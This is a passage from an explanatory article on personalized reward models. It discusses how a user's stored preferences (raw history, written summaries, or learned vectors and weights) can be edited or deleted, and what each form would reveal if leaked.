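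An edited summary would also have to change the scores in the way Ines expects. If the reward model was trained on machine-written summaries, a sentence in her own words may change its scores only slightly. Developers could check this with a version of the label reversal test, replacing "prefers short answers" with "prefers long answers" to see whether the predictions change.

Ines can't read a 512-number vector or correct it directly. She could change it by making new choices, or the service could show her pairs of responses and which one the model predicts she would choose. Eight weights are easier to explain if their base functions have clear labels. For example, a service could present PReF's "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness" direction as a slider. But the label is only GPT-4's description of the direction, so moving the slider might also change things the label doesn't mention.

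Deleting a choice is simplest with raw examples, because the service can remove that comparison and any cached copy. With a summary, several sentences may depend on the deleted choice, so the safe method is to write a new summary from the remaining choices. The service must recompute vectors and weights, but P-TTT could subtract the deleted comparison's update from its stored sum, since each update is independent.

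None of these steps removes a choice from a shared model that was trained on it. Wang and colleagues' raw-example models probably memorized many of their training comparisons, so a shared model can retain traces of individual choices. Nam and colleagues recommend removing sensitive information before training any reward model or summarizer that uses personal data.

### What a leak would expose

A leaked raw history exposes more about a user than a leaked summary or vector. If Ines had once asked about a medical test, the leak would include her exact question, including any names or dates in it. The cached keys and values are computed directly from that text, so a service should protect them as carefully as the history itself.

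A summary exposes less detail, but anyone can read it without the model. It may also contain a sensitive and possibly wrong inference about Ines. The summarizer may mention topics even when told to leave them out. One PLUS summary that Nam and colleagues published mentions a PRISM participant's questions about charities and architecture, despite such an instruction.

Someone who has only a user's vector can learn little from it. An attacker who also has the reward model could score pairs of responses on politics, religion or health and see which ones the model predicts Ines would prefer. A vector with 512 numbers may also contain traces of the questions she asked, and it could identify her if it appeared in two supposedly anonymous datasets. Eight weights can hold less information about her questions, but someone who also has the base functions can still use the weights to learn the preferences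 they were fitted to predict.
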